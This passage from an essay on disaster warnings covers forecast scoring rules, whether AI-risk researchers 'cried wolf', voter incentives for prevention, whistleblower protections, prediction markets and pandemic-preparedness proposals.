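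Real forecasters show the same pattern. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, studied economic forecasts from a *Wall Street Journal* survey and found that people who correctly called extreme events tended to have worse records overall. Someone who makes many extreme forecasts will occasionally be right. The bank analyst Meredith Whitney, for example, became famous for foreseeing trouble at Citigroup before the 2008 crisis, but in 2010 she wrongly predicted a wave of defaults by American cities and towns.

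This is a reason not to trust people merely because they once predicted an extreme event correctly, but not every correct warning is a lucky guess. Before the Challenger launch, Roger Boisjoly could explain why cold rubber would fail to seal a joint, and that explanation was evidence whether or not he had ever predicted anything else.

### Scoring every forecast

It is fairer to score all of a person's forecasts, including those about disasters that never came. The best-known way to do this is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a flood a 5 per cent chance scores 0.05², or 0.0025, if it doesn't come and 0.95², or 0.9025, if it does.

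Suppose there are 100 possible disasters, and five of them happen. Someone who said 5 per cent every time has an average score of

(5 × 0.9025 + 95 × 0.0025)/100 = 0.0475

The table compares this with two other forecasters. The last column uses another method, the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| What the forecaster always said | Brier score, all 100 | Brier score, the five disasters only | Logarithmic score, all 100 |
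|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0499 | 0.998 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.9025 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.77 | 0.01 | 2.19 |

The person who said 90 per cent was badly wrong over all 100 dangers, since only five became disasters. But if we look only at those five, that person seems to have forecast much better than the one who correctly put the overall rate at 5 per cent.

Both scores are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes there is a 5 per cent chance but says 20 per cent to get attention, her expected Brier score worsens from 0.0475 to 0.07. But if people score only the forecasts made before disasters, she does best by always saying 100 per cent.

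The Brier score only slightly penalises large underestimates of the risk of rare disasters. The forecaster who said 0.1 per cent to everything was wrong by a factor of 50 but scored only slightly worse than the one who said 5 per cent. The town's threshold for strengthening its dam was 0.2 per cent, so it would act on the 5 per cent forecast and ignore the 0.1 per cent one.

The logarithmic score separates them much better, and it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who called a disaster impossible before it happened. Lerch and colleagues also give theoretical reasons for preferring it when comparing forecasters. For people who care mostly about extreme outcomes, they discuss scores that give those outcomes extra weight while still rewarding honesty.

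### How little a quiet year proves

Forecasters' scores take a long time to become informative when the events are rare. Before 2000, some computer experts put the chance of a Y2K catastrophe at only 10 per cent. Afterwards, Communications of the ACM's *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice* accused such experts of rushing into print with their most negative thoughts and offered "a resounding raspberry" to those who had predicted disaster. But a forecast of 10 per cent implies a 90 per cent chance of no catastrophe, so the quiet New Year was only about 1.1 times as likely under a forecast of zero as under a forecast of 10 per cent.

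If an analyst gives ten unrelated dangers a 5 per cent chance each and none of them happens, a critic might say the true chance of each was 0.5 per cent. The chance that none of the ten would happen is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, if the analyst is right, and 0.995¹⁰, or about 95 per cent, if the critic is right. The outcome is therefore about 1.6 times as likely if the critic is right. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the critic a 61 per cent chance.

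After sixty quiet results, the evidence favours the critic strongly, by about 16 to 1. If one of the sixty dangers had come true, the evidence would favour the critic by only about 1.5 to 1, because a disaster is ten times as likely on the analyst's figure as on the critic's.

These calculations assume that nobody acted on the warnings. If people did act, and their precautions stopped half of the disasters, sixty quiet results favour the critic by only about 4 to 1. If the precautions always worked, the quiet results are no evidence either way. This is the prophet's paradox, and it is why a record should include what people did about each warning as well as how it turned out.

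The sixty dangers also have to be separate. If the analyst repeats a warning every month, neither she nor her critics should count it more than once.

### Did AI researchers cry wolf?

People who worry about AI often hear that they have raised false alarms before. Checking this requires knowing who predicted what, by when, and with what probability. These are some of the best-known warnings.

| Who warned | What they warned of | Stated probability | Deadline |
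|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | People might use its language model GPT-2 to write fake news and spam | None | None |
| An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, 2023 | Loss of control and other risks, as reasons for a six-month pause | None | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | AI more intelligent than people | None, and "without much confidence" | 2028 to 2043 |
| Experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% (median) | 2100 |
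| Worried participants in the 2023 study of disagreement | AI causes an existential catastrophe | 20% (median) | 2100 |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | Above 10% | 2036 |

None of these deadlines has passed. The closest case to a false alarm is OpenAI's warning about GPT-2. The company held back the full model for about nine months, then released it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay may have been unnecessary, but OpenAI was worried about spam and propaganda rather than a global catastrophe.

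The lack of a catastrophe since 2023 is almost no evidence against the larger warnings. If a 20 per cent risk by 2100 were spread evenly, the chance of no catastrophe by now would have been 99 per cent, and the worried participants expected most of the danger to come later. Even if everyone is alive in 2036, that will favour someone who said zero over someone who said 10 per cent by only 1.1 to 1, and if Hubinger turns out to be right, nobody will be alive to correct the score.

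This defends the forecasters against the charge that they were wrong, but it also means they can't yet claim these forecasts as successes. People who decline to give dates or probabilities, as Yudkowsky often has, are even harder to judge. A warning that AI could become dangerous at any time may be correct, but a critic can fairly ask what evidence would count against it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who announced that AGI was imminent were badly wrong. He says that by overselling the technology, they gave AI companies free publicity and made governments eager to seize it. He fears that nobody will listen when true AGI arrives. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says this community's predictions were wrong "nearly without exception".

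The essay doesn't list the predictions, however. Its one specific example is a post by the physicist Max Tegmark, which Marcus concedes may not be representative. Part of his own case has also weakened. In summer 2025 he dismissed forecasts of AGI within two or three years, partly because he could hardly find a field in which language models worked without human help. AI agents now do a good deal of software work by themselves, and the tournament's forecasters, including the experts, underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Anyone who confidently names a year for AGI should still lose credit if it hasn't arrived by then. But that would be a mistake about timing, and Marcus himself thinks even 10 or 20 years would not be long to prepare.

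Defenders also object that critics treat calls for regulation as failed predictions. Asking for a pause does not mean predicting a disaster without one, just as asking for a drilling survey does not mean predicting that the dam will fail. They are right, but some proposals do look too strict in hindsight. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict safety rules for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations, although models trained with more were already in public use. Such a proposal sounds like a claim that those models were dangerous, so people who make one should say how likely they think the danger is.

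Grace writes on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that several people had asked her whether AI safety researchers cried wolf over an earlier GPT model. She replied that she knew of nobody who had, then regretted answering so quickly, because her reply implied that even one unfulfilled warning would be shameful. She points out that many unfulfilled warnings are worth putting up with when a wolf attack would do far more damage than a false alarm. She accepts that this reasoning could excuse an alarmist forever, so she proposes collecting detailed track records for people and movements and scoring them properly.

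Such a record would have to include forecasts about nearer and less extreme events, since nobody can wait until 2100. Forecasters have already answered two suitable questions, one on whether METR or a similar group will find dangerous abilities in AI by 2030 and one on large accidents caused by AI. The questions would need to be chosen before the answers are known, or critics and supporters would each pick the forecasts that helped their case. Individuals should also be scored by name first, because in a large movement someone will have predicted almost any outcome.

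The record should also include people who said there was nothing to worry about. If a sceptic gives an accident a 0.1 per cent chance and it happens, the logarithmic score penalises the sceptic far more heavily than a worried researcher who gave a 5 per cent chance to an accident that didn't happen. Even so, a good score on forecasts about accidents and mathematics tests would be little evidence of whether someone is right about extinction.

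## Arrangements that make it safer to warn and worth it to prevent

A fair record of forecasts would help the engineer the next time she gives a warning, but it would do little for the councillors who listened to her. They spent $300,000 on drilling and lowering the reservoir, and at the next election they can show voters only that the dam is still standing. Governments will spend more on prevention if voters reward it, but political scientists disagree about whether voters do.

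### Do voters reward prevention?

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared the results of American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election, in almost all of the country's 3,141 counties. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences. They compared each county with itself over time, so that lasting differences between counties, such as regular flooding or consistent Republican voting, couldn't distort the results.

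The president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points of the vote where disaster relief rose from $1 to $10 per person. On average, it took about $27,000 of relief to win one extra vote. Only payments to individuals had this effect, and money for work such as clearing debris won no votes. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, even when a president started and finished the project within one term. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

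Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 in the long run. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the one-cycle figure runs from about $1.60 to $13, so even the low end is more than the dollar spent. They acknowledge that the next dollar would probably do less good than the average one, because governments tend to start with the most urgent projects.

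Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters are indifferent to prevention. In 2021 they asked 2,932 Americans whether spending on prevention or relief should come first, and 69 per cent chose prevention while 20 per cent chose relief. They also described an imaginary governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention helped the governor's chances 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. A second survey in 2023, when people were thinking less about Covid-19, also found a strong preference for prevention. Voters in real referendums seem to agree. The researchers found 12 state ballot measures devoted to disaster preparedness, 11 of which state legislatures had put to voters at general elections. Voters approved nine of those 11, or 82 per cent, compared with 75 per cent of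 all such referendums over a similar period.

Both sets of results could be right. People in the survey knew what the governor had done because the researchers told them, and people voting in a referendum can read about the project on the ballot. But someone voting for president has probably never heard of the drain that kept her street dry. Gilens and colleagues suggest that this is why prevention wins so few votes.

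Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, and found that the public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Legislators typically think people care more about relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that Short told officials to feel "emboldened" to invest in prevention. Officials might reasonably want better evidence than findings about a hypothetical governor before they risk an election on it.

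There is a little evidence that prevention wins votes when people can see it. In the late 1990s FEMA, the federal emergency agency, gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each for prevention projects that involved local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did about 2 per cent better in those places between 1996 and 2000 than elsewhere. They call this only suggestive, because the communities may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area. People there credited the programme with limiting the damage.

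### When voters have reason to be suspicious

Voters might oppose prevention even if they understand its value. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters don't know their politicians' motives. The voters are fully rational and certain that their politicians spend too little on prevention, but they re-elect most of them and would punish any politician who spent more.

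A simpler, invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose one town in ten needs an expensive flood wall, and 80 of 100 mayors are honest and would propose one only if their town needed it. The other 20 would propose a wall whether or not it was needed, to benefit friends in the concrete business. Eight honest mayors and 20 crooked ones would then propose walls, so a mayor who does so has a 71 per cent chance of being crooked. Voters who can't judge the flood risk are right to vote that mayor out. Honest mayors who want to keep their jobs stop proposing walls, and so do the crooked ones. Nearly all of them win re-election, and the towns that need walls don't get them.

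If this is the problem, publicity alone won't solve it, because voters already know who proposed the wall. An independent inspector would help more. Suppose she approves 90 per cent of the walls that towns need and 10 per cent of the others. When she approves a wall, there is only a 33 per cent chance that the mayor is crooked and an 83 per cent chance that the town needs the wall. However, the people Gilens and colleagues surveyed generally didn't see the risk of waste or corruption as a compelling reason to prefer relief, so suspicion may matter less than the model implies.

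### Rules agreed in advance

Grace ends her essay on fire alarms with a list of ways to make warning easier, and several of them involve deciding what to do before the danger arrives. For example, a dean can make a rule that students must leave the dormitory whenever the alarm rings. The dean then decides only once, and nobody has to feel foolish when the alarm goes off, because the students are just obeying the rule. For AI, Grace suggests choosing measurable signs of danger, getting respected people to agree on what to do if those signs appear, and publishing how close we are to them.

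Such a rule could have helped in Joplin, where local officials hesitated to sound the sirens a second time. Sounding them for every tornado warning that covered the city would have given residents about 21 more minutes, though it would also have produced many false alarms over the years.

Grace thinks the measure behind an alarm needn't be accurate for the alarm to work, but the siren in Carnation suggests that accuracy matters once people have heard a few false alarms. Suppose 100 cities test their sewage for a new virus every week, and each test has a 1 per cent chance of a false positive. If cities closed their schools after one positive result, there would be about 52 needless closures a year in total. Requiring a second positive result a week later would cut this to about one every two years, if the errors were independent. But in an epidemic that doubles every three days, a week's delay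 means about five times as many cases. A better rule would start with something easy after one positive result, such as testing again the next day, and save disruptive measures like school closures for stronger evidence.

Rules also fail when their makers change them as soon as they become inconvenient. A company may promise to stop training a model if the model passes a test of dangerous abilities, then decide, when the model passes, that the test was too strict. The company might be right, so there has to be a way to correct a bad rule. An honest correction is more likely if the decision belongs to people who don't profit from the model.

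### An official whose job is to warn

Grace suggests that AI companies could appoint the equivalent of a fire warden, who would follow each project's safety analysis and have the authority to stop the project. Day and Dennis, a marketing professor and a management consultant, likewise recommend making one person in a company accountable for "collecting the paranoia" about an issue.

Dennis learned this from a failed warning. In 2015 his team told New Zealand businesses that a pandemic could disrupt their supply chains. Two companies had commissioned the study, and the team had interviewed senior officials and supply chain experts from many of the country's largest firms, but neither the government nor the companies made noticeable changes. Dennis now thinks the report was too dense and should have come with a video and a meeting of influential people. This is one person's view of one failure,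 so it is weak evidence that a warden or a video would have changed the outcome.

Giving someone the job of warning makes it safer to risk a false alarm, because a warden who gives one has done what the company pays for, whereas an ordinary engineer would look foolish. It also means everyone knows who is at fault if a disaster comes without a warning. But a warden still needs authority and some protection from dismissal. The county physician in Gunnison had too little authority at first, and David Sencer lost his job at the CDC after the swine flu campaign.

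A warden may also warn too often. Suppose he loses one point for a false alarm, gains four for a correct warning, and loses 95 for staying silent before a disaster. By the formula for the private threshold, he will warn whenever the chance of disaster is above 1 per cent. That threshold is fine for requesting an inspection but too low for asking a town to close its schools. If every warning also brings his office extra money worth more than one point to him, he gains by warning even when there is no danger.

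Something like this may have happened in the late 1950s, when the US Air Force wanted more missiles and estimated that the Soviet Union had far more of them than satellites later found. Computer consultants similarly stood to gain from alarm about the Y2K bug. Public fear can also lead to overspending, even when no office is seeking a larger budget. Healy and Malhotra suggest that American politicians may have paid too much attention to airline security after the attacks of September 2001 because voters could see it.

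The simplest safeguard is to give the office that issues warnings the same budget whether it finds ten threats or none. Someone else should decide how to respond to each warning, and the office should have to state a probability so that others can score its record. These arrangements are hard to keep in place when the office has to persuade a parliament every year that it is still necessary, because a long quiet period looks like a reason to close it, which gives its staff a reason to find something frightening.

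### Smaller rooms and evidence people can cite

A warden can't notice everything, so other people need to feel able to speak too. Grace suggests dividing them into smaller groups. If 500 people in an auditorium hear an alarm, each can see hundreds of others sitting still. If the same people are in 100 rooms of five, some groups will probably leave (about ten, if even one room in ten would leave without prompting), and the rest may follow when they see people going. For a meeting, Grace recommends that people discuss the question with one other person, then in a small group, and finally in front of everyone.

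The 1976 vaccine advisers, who kept their estimates of the chance of a swine flu pandemic to themselves, might have benefited from this. If each had written down a number beforehand and a secretary had read the numbers out without names, nobody would have had to go first. They might then have more seriously discussed Russell Alexander's question about storing the vaccine. This is a guess, and Grace doesn't cite any test of small rooms either. Small groups can also make things worse if everybody has the same worries, or if the first speaker persuades the rest. Writing down estimates before discussion guards against the second problem but not the first.

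People also find it easier to express a worry if they can point to evidence that others will accept. Grace helped run a survey in which the median machine-learning expert gave about a 5 per cent chance that highly advanced AI would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction. An official raising the subject can cite that figure. If it proved wrong, she would look less foolish than if she had relied on her own judgement, because many experts would have been wrong too.

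A survey of experts is evidence of what they think, but they may have copied one another or thought about the question for only a minute. The wording can also change the answers enormously, as the Forecasting Research Institute found when it asked the public for odds instead of percentages. A single number that everyone quotes can start an availability cascade. A survey result is therefore a good reason to hold a meeting about the danger, but weak support for any particular law.

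### Lending a good reputation to a neglected danger

Experts won't answer surveys about a subject if they are embarrassed to be seen taking it seriously. Price, the astronomer Martin Rees, the investor Jaan Tallinn and others hoped to reduce this embarrassment when they planned the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012. When Price remarked that some of the dangers they wanted to study had a poor reputation, Rees replied that this was why the project was important. They decided the centre could be a "reputational counterweight", using Cambridge's good name to make neglected dangers more respectable.

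In 2017 the centre held a workshop on whether science needs to protect its mavericks when they warn of catastrophes. Some speakers felt that working on nanotechnology, AI, geoengineering or cold fusion had damaged their reputations. The organisers asked whether they could create a "Maverick Room", where such people could be useful without other scientists driving them out.

AI risk has become much more respectable since 2012, but it is hard to say how much of this is due to the centre, because AI improved enormously and well-known researchers began to worry in public. Price is also describing an institution he co-founded. His own record on cold fusion shows how this approach can go wrong, since a university that repeatedly backs claims like Andrea Rossi's will soon lose some of the reputation that makes its backing useful.

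The founders also wanted to find out which dangers could safely be set aside, which partly answers this problem. A centre that publishes the dangers it has investigated and dismissed gives people more reason to believe its warnings about others. Publishing them also makes it less embarrassing to investigate a danger, because people can no longer assume that anyone who does so believes in it.

### Protecting people who report a danger

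An employee who warns of a danger can lose her job as well as her reputation. Whistleblower laws reduce that risk by forbidding companies to punish people for reporting problems. But many of these laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, so they help little when a new technology poses dangers that nobody has regulated yet.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees of companies that develop the most advanced AI models when they report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The largest developers must also let these employees report such dangers anonymously within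 the company.

These protections apply only to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. They cover reports to the authorities, to managers and to colleagues who can investigate, but not posts on social media. Jacob Coxon trained models and posted his warning on X, so the act would probably not have protected him if he had still worked at Anthropic at the time. A federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 aimed to protect AI workers nationwide, including those who report a danger that breaks no law. The European Union's general whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026.

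California's law is too new to show whether it makes people more willing to speak. Even under a good law, a court that orders a company to give someone her job back can't make her colleagues trust her or another company hire her, which matters in an industry with few employers. It is also unclear whether a 5 per cent chance of disaster would count as a "substantial" danger. If it doesn't, the law protects people only when they are fairly sure, which may be too late for a rare disaster.

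### Betting on disasters

Someone who is afraid to speak could place a bet instead. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If a contract for a pandemic this year costs five cents, traders as a group put the chance at roughly 5 per cent. The Manhattan Institute's *Pandemic Preparedness* recommends such markets as one way to estimate the chance of a pandemic of a given severity by a given date. A scientist with worrying evidence could make money by buying contracts while they are cheap. She would not have to persuade a committee or give her name, and everyone else would see the warning in the rising price.

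Prediction markets work badly for the worst disasters. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect the winnings. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of this therefore has no financial reason to pay even one cent for a contract that pays out if it happens, so the price would be close to zero whatever people believed. A war or pandemic that closed the banks would cause a milder version of the same problem.

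The price of a contract on a rare disaster that would leave the banks open may instead be too high. Suppose the true chance of a pandemic this year is one in 1,000, and a contract that pays a dollar if one occurs costs two cents. A trader who bets against the pandemic has to put up 98 cents for a year to make two. If she can earn 4 per cent interest at a bank, she won't bet until the price is close to four cents. Forecasters can therefore learn little about the chance from a price between zero and four cents, unless the market pays interest on traders' stakes.

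Acting on the price can also make it misleading. If a government always intervenes when the price reaches ten cents, and its measures always work, nobody should pay ten cents for the contract, because the intervention will make it worthless. The price would stay below ten cents even if the disaster would be certain without intervention. As in the prophet's paradox, the person who gave the warning loses credit when the disaster is prevented, but here they also lose money.

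Prediction markets are more useful for early signs of trouble that people can check within weeks, such as the number of patients with unexplained pneumonia that a city's hospitals will admit by the end of the month. Contracts on these signs pay out soon, usually before any prevention has taken effect. But traders can be slow to react, as stock traders were in February 2020.

### Money committed while people are paying attention

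An early warning is of little use if the money for a response has run out. Alex Tabarrok argues in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *A Pandemic Trust Fund* (2020) that governments at first acted on warnings of a pandemic. President George W. Bush started a national plan in 2005, with money for new vaccine technology and a stockpile of masks and ventilators. In 2006 California decided to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on emergency medical equipment, including mobile hospitals. No pandemic came, and much of the federal plan lapsed. California cut off the money for its stockpile in 2011, when it faced a $26 billion deficit, and the mobile hospitals never treated anyone.

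Public interest in prevention can fade quickly even after a disaster. In late 2006, a little over a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008 only 2 per cent named hurricane protection as their top concern, according to the surveys that Healy and Malhotra cite. The second figure counts only people's first choice, so the real fall was probably smaller. California made better use of the attention Katrina brought. Experts had called the levees in its Central Valley a "ticking time bomb" before Katrina, but voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control after the hurricane, in November 2006.

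Tabarrok proposes spending a large amount at once in return for lasting protection. His example is contracts in which the American defence department helps pay for a vaccine factory, and the company promises to keep capacity available for emergencies for up to 25 years. The company uses the factory for its own products in the meantime, which keeps the equipment in working order. Later governments save little by cancelling, because most of the money has already been spent.

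Tabarrok also proposes a Pandemic Trust Fund that would hold $250 billion in government bonds. At 3 per cent interest, it would provide $7.5 billion a year for preparation without an annual argument over the budget. He accepts that the fund would be an accounting fiction, since the government would be paying interest to itself. He thinks it would work anyway, because politicians treat money differently when it is set aside for a purpose. The American pension system has had a similar fund since 1937, and when that fund ran short in the 1970s and early 1980s, the government set up a commission to rescue it.

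That comparison is a little generous. Tens of millions of pensioners would notice immediately if Congress took their money, whereas hardly anyone would notice a cut in pandemic research. The $7.5 billion would also have to come from taxes or borrowing. Whether the fund would be worth it depends on how much harm it prevented. The Conversable Economist's *prepping for the next pandemic* (2025) notes that reducing the harm from Covid-19 by a tenth would have saved the United States more than 100,000 lives and $1 trillion. If the fund could do that, it would pay for itself if the chance of such a pandemic was above 0.75 per cent a year. There have been two on that scale since 1900, or about 1.6 per cent a year. Nobody knows whether $7.5 billion a year would reduce the harm by a tenth, and Tabarrok expects some of it to be wasted.

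Companies can commit themselves in a similar way. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, Toyota required its suppliers to hold enough computer chips for up to six months of production. Day and Dennis report that Toyota ran at 92 per cent of capacity in the first half of 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, while Ford and General Motors ran at 60 per cent. Toyota differed from them in other ways too, but the stockpile plausibly explains much of the gap. Toyota may have found it easier than a government would to keep the policy through the ten quiet years between the two events, because it didn't face elections.

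### Tabarrok's plan for the next pandemic

The trust fund is one of six proposals in a paper that Tabarrok published in 2025 and summarises in *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* on Marginal Revolution. He blames the poor response to Covid-19 on short-sighted voters, agencies that can block one another, and officials' fear of blame. He expects these problems to continue, so he looks for measures that would work despite them.

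| Proposal | Problem it gets round | What it still needs from politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Testing sewage for viruses | Officials recognise outbreaks late | Regular funding, and a decision to act on the results |
| Prediction markets | Bad news travels slowly through official channels | Legal permission |
| A library of vaccines developed in advance | Nobody hurries until people are dying | About $3 billion, mostly once |
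| Trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Ordinary vaccine trials can take many months | Approval during an emergency |
| A trust fund | Budgets shrink when attention fades | One large vote, and restraint afterwards |
| Temporary bodies that combine government and business | Agencies built for routine work are slow | A leader who sets one up in time |

Prediction markets need the least political support, because private companies can run them if the law allows it. A library of vaccines that have already been through early human trials needs the next least. The World Health Organization listed 11 especially dangerous viruses in 2016, and researchers estimated that taking at least one vaccine for each through those trials would cost $2.8 to $3.7 billion. The trial results don't deteriorate in storage as masks do. When Covid-19 arrived, the American stockpile held about 35 million N95 masks,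 many of them more than ten years old, and health workers would have needed about 3.5 billion. A vaccine library can still become outdated if a virus changes, and the final trials would still need funding.

Sewage testing detects an outbreak even if sick people stay away from doctors, but it still depends on politics, because officials can ignore the results or stop the tests. Khullar's *How Prepared Are We for a Public-Health Emergency?* describes an article in which Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, argued that the country should largely stop looking for new pathogens, assessing their risk to people and developing vaccines and drugs against them. An administration that took his advice would also end the vaccine library, though it couldn't undo the trials already finished.

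The last two proposals would have to overcome resistance during a crisis. According to Dinerstein's *We Were Warned. We Still Failed*, scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine two days after the virus's genetic code appeared online, and testing took almost all of the rest of the year. Deliberately infecting 50 to 100 volunteers could give results within weeks or months. But Dinerstein, a doctor, objects that infecting healthy people conflicts with a physician's duty to do no harm. Tabarrok suggests that an institution such as the military should oversee these trials, because it is used to weighing risks to individuals against benefits to everyone. That would move the decision away from doctors, but a politician would still have to defend it if a volunteer died.

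Tabarrok's model for temporary bodies is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up Covid-19 vaccines. He prefers such bodies to reorganising permanent agencies, because the United States created the Department of Homeland Security after 2001 for much the same purpose and was still slow in 2020. Warp Speed had no established supporters in Congress and had to take money from other programmes, while well-organised airlines and their unions helped to secure about $60 billion for their staff. A trust fund would have solved Warp Speed's funding problem. Dinerstein worries that bodies outside the normal rules invite favouritism and waste, and wants strict time limits and close monitoring. Close monitoring could slow them, however, since Tabarrok argues that Warp Speed was fast partly because it escaped the usual rules on hiring, purchasing and oversight.
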